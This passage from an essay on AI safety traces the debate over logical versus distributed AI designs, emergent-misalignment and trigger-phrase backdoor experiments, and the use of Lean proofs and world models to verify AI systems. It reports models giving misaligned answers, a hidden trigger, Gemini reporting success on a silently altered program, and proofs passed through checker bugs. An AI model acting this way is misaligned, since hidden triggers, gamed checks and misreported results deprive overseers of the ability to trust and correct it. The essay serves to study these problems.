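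Loosemore and his critics were largely discussing different kinds of rigidity. The doctrine as he first stated it concerns rigidity of conclusions, while his critics were defending a prediction about rigidity of goals. The four rules entail neither, because a system that reasons soundly can still withdraw premises and doubt its plans, as Shakey's monitor did, and the rules don't mention goals. Yudkowsky's example from 2008 was a neural network that had learned to recognise smiling faces, and he asked whether a superintelligence built around it would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. That machine has no clear atoms, yet its goal is as rigid as the nanny's. A goal is rigid when the machine has a fixed standard of success and no reason to revise it. The four rules do entail rigidity of parts, which is the target of the argument about tangled mechanisms but hardly came up in the debate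 about the nanny.

### Checking code

Loosemore's practical remedy was separate checking code that compares a plan with what the programmers say they intended and steps in if the two conflict. Yudkowsky had called something of the kind "an extremely good idea". But he warned in 2011 that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains because that was the easiest way to do it. Loosemore asked why it would do that without first checking whether they minded. He thought Yudkowsky had ranked efficiency above every other directive without saying so, and that designers could easily rank it lower.

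Each of them was right about a different design. If the programmers' satisfaction is a quantity to maximise, a powerful machine will look for easy ways to raise it, such as rewiring the programmers. The machine can't trade their consent for efficiency if every plan must have that consent first. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner already put protected conditions above the user's goal. It was a logical planner, so a design can include checking code and still be based on logic.

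A veto works only if the machine recognises what it should veto. In the discussion of the essay, Loosemore described a machine that checks whether each plan gives people choices or forces them. If the plan involves force, the machine consults people, everyone on the planet if necessary, and gives up the plan if anyone objects or if even the experts can't understand it. This would be very safe but often useless. In a care home with a stomach infection, one resident who objects to staying in her room could block the whole quarantine.

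A more serious difficulty is that the machine needs the designers' concept of force. A commenter pointed out that the machine's concept might match theirs in every case they tested but differ in some odd case that mattered. If it searches hard for plans that people approve after hearing an explanation, it will tend to find plans with misleading explanations. The designers would have to be sure that the checking code counted manipulation as force.

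### Swarm relaxation

Loosemore answered that this difficulty comes from thinking in terms of precise rules. He wanted designers to give up all four of them and build what he called a swarm relaxation intelligence. Its atoms may mean nothing by themselves and are likely to contain active machinery. It thinks by weak-constraint relaxation and holds its goals the same way, as a very large number of mild constraints with no central statement to misread.

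He argued that nobody would need to write manipulation into such a system's checking code. The concept of manipulation has links to deception, deception to harm, and harm to unfriendliness, so a plan to manipulate people would conflict with thousands of constraints at once. He expected two systems of this kind to arrive at much the same concepts, with no odd cases where they suddenly disagreed. A few stray constraints would matter as little as a few stray molecules in a gas. Designers would also raise the machine from an infant state and watch its motives as it grew.

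As evidence, Loosemore said that nobody had built a Canonical Logical AI with general intelligence, while about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences existed, namely people. He described existing AI designs as a continuum in which engineers add more and more sanity checks to rigid systems. At the far end is a swarm relaxation system, which does nothing but check.

People are poor evidence that such a design is safe, since they have plenty of context and often use it to harm one another. One commenter suggested the market economy as another example, in which billions of participants adjust to one another under their own constraints, sometimes with stupid results. The comparison with a gas also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a machine has 1,000 constraints about honesty, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the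 constraints are wrong is practically zero, but if the machine learned them all from the same bad examples, there may be a 30% chance that they are all wrong.

The commenter who had raised the problem of concepts came to agree with Loosemore in part. If manipulation is a natural category that different learners tend to find, designers could rely on it. If a system handled many changes of setting without going wrong, that would be evidence that it had the right concepts. But the commenter knew of no formal theory that guaranteed good behaviour in cases unlike the training examples, and thought it worth preparing for the possibility that the system would fail in such cases.

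### The forecasts and the neural networks

Loosemore ended his essay by predicting that Canonical Logical AI would always produce systems less intelligent than people. He expected real intelligence to follow once researchers took up swarm relaxation, and the new systems to be "inherently stable".

Loosemore was right about where general ability would come from. Cyc, NARS and OpenCog never became general intelligences, and the systems that can now hold a conversation, write software and do mathematics are large neural networks. In 2015 he had already cited the success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as an example of what he meant.

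Language models only partly fit Loosemore's description, however. They weigh many weak influences against one another, but they compute each word in one pass through a fixed series of layers instead of adjusting until they settle. Engineers also train them against explicit numerical targets, first for predicting text and then for producing answers that score well. A training target is the sort of single point of failure he wanted to avoid, even if the values it produces are spread across the network.

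Deep learning also provides an example of the unexplained mechanisms that Loosemore predicted in his reply to the blogger. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. It made training much faster, which they attributed to each layer receiving steadier inputs. Three years later Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT deliberately disturbed those inputs and found that the method still worked. The original explanation was mostly wrong, so engineers had been relying on a method that they could not correctly explain.

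Loosemore has proved closer to right than Bensinger about when machines gain understanding. Bensinger assumed that programmers would have to define good behaviour for a machine too simple to understand them, but language models could follow ordinary English long before they were powerful enough to take over anything. In 2022 Anthropic used this ability in constitutional AI, a method close to checking code, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles, rewrites the answers and then trains on the results. Bensinger's distinction between understanding and caring still applies, because a model can understand the principles but act on them only as far as its training makes it do so.

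### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published an experiment that bears on the prediction of stability. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples discusses ethics, people or AI.

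The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. On eight selected questions, they classified about 20% of its answers as misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

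Models that the team trained on secure code stayed normal, as did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. It mattered that the assistant appeared to be harming someone who trusted it. The team also trained a model on data in which the flawed code appeared only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise.

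Other groups soon looked inside such models. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models far smaller than GPT-4o, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and deleting a single direction from the model's internal activity removed most of the effect. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after the bad training. They found a feature that responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and raising or lowering it made the misbehaviour stronger or weaker. A few hundred good examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. The original team published its work in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported misaligned answers in up to about half of cases for the newer GPT-4.1.

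These results support part of Loosemore's view. He said that in a system with distributed concepts, deception, harm and unfriendliness would be linked without anyone writing rules to connect them, and in these models they are. The security class shows that context matters too. But because the concepts are linked, training that disturbs one can shift the others, and 6,000 examples from a narrow field changed how the model answered questions about human beings. A single direction accounts for most of that change, which makes it close to the single point of failure that distributed values were supposed to remove.

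The experiments test his prediction only indirectly. Language models aren't the relaxing systems he proposed, the researchers set out to train in bad behaviour, and even then most of GPT-4o's answers stayed normal. Someone could corrupt a logical system with less effort by editing one goal, but an engineer who read the list of goals could find that edit. An engineer who didn't know the trigger phrase could run ordinary tests on the trigger-phrase model for a long time without finding anything wrong.

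## 2016–2026: Formal proof as a check on systems that are not logical inside

If testing fails to find a hidden trigger phrase in a network, an engineer might hope to prove that there is none. In 2016 Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry at Berkeley described what it would take to apply formal verification to machine learning. A year later Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved some properties of real neural networks that steered drones away from collisions. Those networks had 300 units each. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody knows how to state most of the properties people would like to prove about them.

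Many researchers now leave the network unreadable and require it to supply a proof along with its answer. A much smaller logical program then checks the proof. The network may find the proof by any means, including luck. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls a language model used in this way "a tireless, fallible generator of candidates". The instability of theorem provers matters less here because it affects the search for a proof, not the check. Löb's obstacle does not arise as long as people decide whether to trust the checker.

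### Five lines of Lean

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as the proof assistant that mathematicians have adopted most widely. The short Lean proof below, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, shows that if Ann has taken her pill and has eaten, then she has eaten and has taken her pill.

```
theorem swap (taken eaten : Prop) : taken ∧ eaten → eaten ∧ taken := by
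  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem, with ∧ for "and". The other four are tactics, instructions to a large helper program that builds the proof. "intro h" assumes that Ann has taken her pill and eaten, and names the assumption h. "apply And.intro" splits the goal into its two halves. The last two lines prove the halves by taking the right part of h and then the left.

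The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof counts, ignores the tactics. It receives the statement and the finished proof, which here is "fun h => And.intro h.right h.left", and checks the proof piece by piece:

1. "fun h => …" is a recipe that starts from any proof h of "taken and eaten". The kernel requires the recipe to produce a proof of "eaten and taken".
2. "And.intro" joins two proofs into a proof of an "and" statement. The kernel therefore requires the first to prove "eaten" and the second to prove "taken".
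3. Since h proves "taken and eaten", its right part proves "eaten", as required.
4. Its left part proves "taken", as required.

If someone swaps the two parts, the kernel rejects the proof because it contains a proof of "taken" where a proof of "eaten" is required. A one-word call to grind, a tactic that borrows methods from SMT solvers, can prove the same theorem. The kernel checks the proof grind builds in the same way, so a fault in grind can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass.

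Authors can still weaken the check. The word "sorry" marks an unfinished step, and Lean lets later steps build on it. The tactic native_decide uses Lean's compiler for part of the work, so readers have to trust much more code. An author can also declare new axioms. Careful readers look for all three. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the main files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 contain none of them and use only Lean's three standard axioms.

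The kernel itself can have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, that passed only because of a bug in the kernel. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker did not have that bug, but Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* warns that this checker had a different bug and that a single malicious proof could exploit both. Independent checkers protect well against accidents, but less well against an opponent who studies all of them.

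### Seventeen million lines

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most purposes. De Moura recalled in an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as writing it. AI has changed that. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean* that in early 2026 a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct.

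This change has affected mathematicians most. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and the nonprofit that develops Lean confirmed it the next day. Nobody will ever read all of it, but a mathematician only needs to check the theorem's short statement and the definitions behind it to know what the kernel has confirmed. The theorem states that every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-known ones at the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half.

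When a proof has no formal version, readers still have to trust its author. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean code, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that results without a formal version might contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others.

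AI has also made it practical to formalise old mathematics on a large scale. The classification of finite simple groups, a kind of periodic table for symmetry, has a proof of some 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. In 2019 a group that included Floris van Doorn wrote only the theorem's statement in Lean, and skipped the proofs by using an axiom that makes every proposition true (van Doorn, 2019, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*). In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalised the whole Stacks Project, including the proofs. Mathematicians have been writing this reference work since 2005, and it runs from college-level algebra to advanced geometry and number theory. The agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of checked Lean, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

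Formalising a published argument can expose a mistake in it. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath formalised a much-cited 2006 paper on particle physics and found that a condition its authors thought sufficient was not. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* reports that he expected the mistake to do little damage to later work, but suspected similar ones in many other physics papers, whose authors tend to spell out fewer details than mathematicians do.

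### World model, specification, verifier

A theorem about prime numbers needs no facts about care homes. To prove anything about what a robot will do to Ann, someone has to describe Ann's surroundings mathematically. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework for doing this, with three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
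- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence that anyone can audit that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

Ideally the verifier supplies a proof that covers every input. Otherwise it may supply a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation or, at the weakest, an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to reflect how much risk society has decided to accept, and the world model to err on the side of caution.

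The care robot's specification might allow it to give a resident a drug that she is allergic to at most once in a million doses. The world model might assume that 5% of residents are allergic to a given drug, and that each of two medical records omits an existing allergy one time in a thousand, independently of the other. If the robot gives a drug only when neither record mentions an allergy, the chance of a harmful dose is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in 20 million, so the verifier approves the robot. But if a clerk copied both records from the same admission form, the two omissions always occur together. The chance is then 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, which is 50 times the limit, although the verifier's calculation was correct given the world model.

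Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing cannot give this kind of assurance. Testers may miss a failure, an attacker may have planted a trigger that is practically impossible to find, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had gone further and called proof the only path to controllable AGI. Their starting point is that even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation. They would use AI to discover algorithms, write them as ordinary code and attach a proof that the code meets its specification. This technique, called proof-carrying code, goes back to George Necula's work in the 1990s. Secure hardware would run only code that came with such a proof. A DNA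 synthesis machine or a drone would not carry out a job without a proof of safety.

They expected most of this deployed code not to be neural networks, whose workings looked too messy to verify. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which his team trained a network to add numbers, then used a program to examine it and write out its algorithm in Python. The team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. In a 2024 test on 62 simple tasks, the method recovered working code for 32. The addition result is encouraging, but language models do far more complicated things, and nobody has extracted programs for most of those.

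### Britain's gatekeeper

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple designed along these lines. As ARIA first described it, the programme would build a "gatekeeper", an AI that uses world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. One part would create a language and platform for models, specifications and proofs. A second would train AI to help experts write the models, and a third would test the result in the real world.

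Two of the three parts have since changed. In late 2025 ARIA stopped pursuing the AI training as planned, because general models were improving so fast that it made more sense to build better tools for them. It then cancelled the second round of funding for real-world applications. The plan for the applications had rested partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous models openly available, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as falsified. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, has two parts: open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents write formal proofs, and applications in cybersecurity. A call for proposals that closed in July sought some teams to build and verify critical software components and others to attack them.

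Most of the achievements that ARIA highlights are groundwork. A team from the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them. ARIA still names energy grids and clinical trials as possible fields, but cybersecurity comes first. This retreat is sensible because it is much easier to state formally that nobody gets into a computer without a password than that a robot does no harm.

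### Proving the wrong statement

Even in software, a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One program, FrodoKEM, packs a message into a list of numbers. The specification called for two bits in each number, which is right for the smallest version of the standard but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and the smallest version passed its tests. Only the test examples for the larger versions exposed the fault.

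The zlib example shows how a reasonable specification can omit something essential. A natural requirement for a compression program is that unpacking a packed file returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it. A cooperative programmer would never submit such a program, but a system that has learned to get its work past the checker with the least effort might. The old worry about rigid goals therefore returns, because the checker enforces the specification as written.

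Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel (2026), in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, collected ways in which a proof can be accepted without establishing what was intended. A definition may make the theorem trivially true, for example by assuming that the program always finishes. A model may also prove something about a different program without saying so. They gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test for that program. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on its own version and reported success. Some proof assistants also let users switch off checking for part of a file, and one of them will then accept that 1 + 1 = 3. Users had reported 83 proofs of falsehoods in another proof assistant, Agda, and nine of these were still unresolved. Anything can be proved from a falsehood, so one such bug would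 undo Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee.

One reader replied that this weakness came from lack of effort, not from any deep difficulty. That seems right about the checkers, and Lean now has a tool meant to withstand deliberately deceptive proofs. The tool does not help with the specification, because no checker can compare a specification with its author's intentions.

This matters most when plain language is translated into formal statements, which models increasingly do themselves. Mathematicians can type a problem into Axiom's system in ordinary language, and the model writes both the Lean statement and the proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In 2025, Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh tested how well models do both steps on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that exist in both English and Lean. Researchers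 had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which together would suggest about 67%. When models had to do both, and only proofs of the problem as stated in English counted, the best result was about 36%. In more than half of the problems, the existing English and Lean versions did not match. After the team corrected them, the best result rose to about 70%. Models have improved a great deal since, but the study also shows that mismatches can remain for years in files that many experts use.

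In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. De Moura said that the proof, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, passed checkers that members of the public had built themselves. But mathematicians were still arguing about whether the proof answers the original question.

The usual remedies are testing specifications and having someone review them. Both help, as the FrodoKEM tests did, but neither proves that a specification is right. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models repair real software and prove the repairs correct, while a panel of language models audits the specifications. The paper calls the panel's verdicts "evidence rather than proof". Neural networks whose workings people cannot read are therefore judging the specifications, the one part that the logical checker cannot judge. As *AI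 with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out, AI has made candidate proofs and designs easier to produce, but that alone does not make them easier to trust.

### A world without axioms

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that even a perfectly translated specification needs a world model, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about a machine in the real world. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), said that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

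Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine shows how difficult this is. Proving that a sequence is safe for humans requires knowing what it does in a body. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The machine could instead prove that a sequence matches nothing on a list of known pathogens. That is feasible and useful, but it would not rule out a new pathogen, which is what a malicious superintelligence would design.

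Defenders answer that when a system really does guarantee something, the reasons are worth writing down as a proof, and that they never promised to discover the rules of nature by logic. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, although no engineer has ever had a complete model of a river. But a capable machine that searches for the best plan under a model will tend to find plans that exploit the model's errors, which a river does not do.

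A cautious model limits this danger but makes the robot harder to approve. If the care home assumed that any two records might come from the same source, the verifier would not approve the robot until someone supplied an independent check. Asking Ann would not count if the admission form had only recorded what she said.

I think Dickson's objection defeats the claim that proof could guarantee safety in general, but not the case for narrower uses of proof. Von Hippel takes much the same view in *Proofs, Not Prayers*. He works on formal methods because they solve some safety problems, but he grants that they would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

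### The four rules inside the checker

None of the four rules holds inside the network, but most of them hold in its output. A Lean file consists of propositions, and every step the kernel accepts preserves truth, provided that the kernel has no bugs. The tactics can be arbitrarily complicated because the kernel checks only the finished proof. Premises from outside are still as uncertain as the nurse's entry about Ann's prescription. Inc. Russia reported that Axiom took three published theorems as axioms when it extended Alpöge's result to a wider family of functions, so the conclusion depends on whether those theorems are true and whether Axiom translated them correctly.

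The rule of clear atoms now applies mainly to the specification, where it matters more than it did for Cyc. A person who cannot read 17 million lines of proof relies entirely on understanding the few lines that state the theorem and the definitions they use. The kernel would accept the same proof if someone renamed every symbol, just as the care robot's engine did.

In March 2026 the physicist Peter Woit discussed in *Formalization of QFT?* a team's announcement that it had formalised a quantum field theory, the kind of theory that describes elementary particles. Physicists have no agreed definition of a quantum field theory, so the team took one from a textbook and proved in Lean that the simplest example satisfies its five axioms. Woit objected that this definition does not cover the theories that describe the forces of nature, and that physicists probably need a different one to make progress.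 He did not doubt the proof, whose mathematics had been settled for decades.

"Harm" is harder to define formally than "quantum field theory". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data. If the care home defines harm as an allergic reaction, an overdose or a fall, the verifier can prove that a robot that keeps Ann in bed all day meets the specification.
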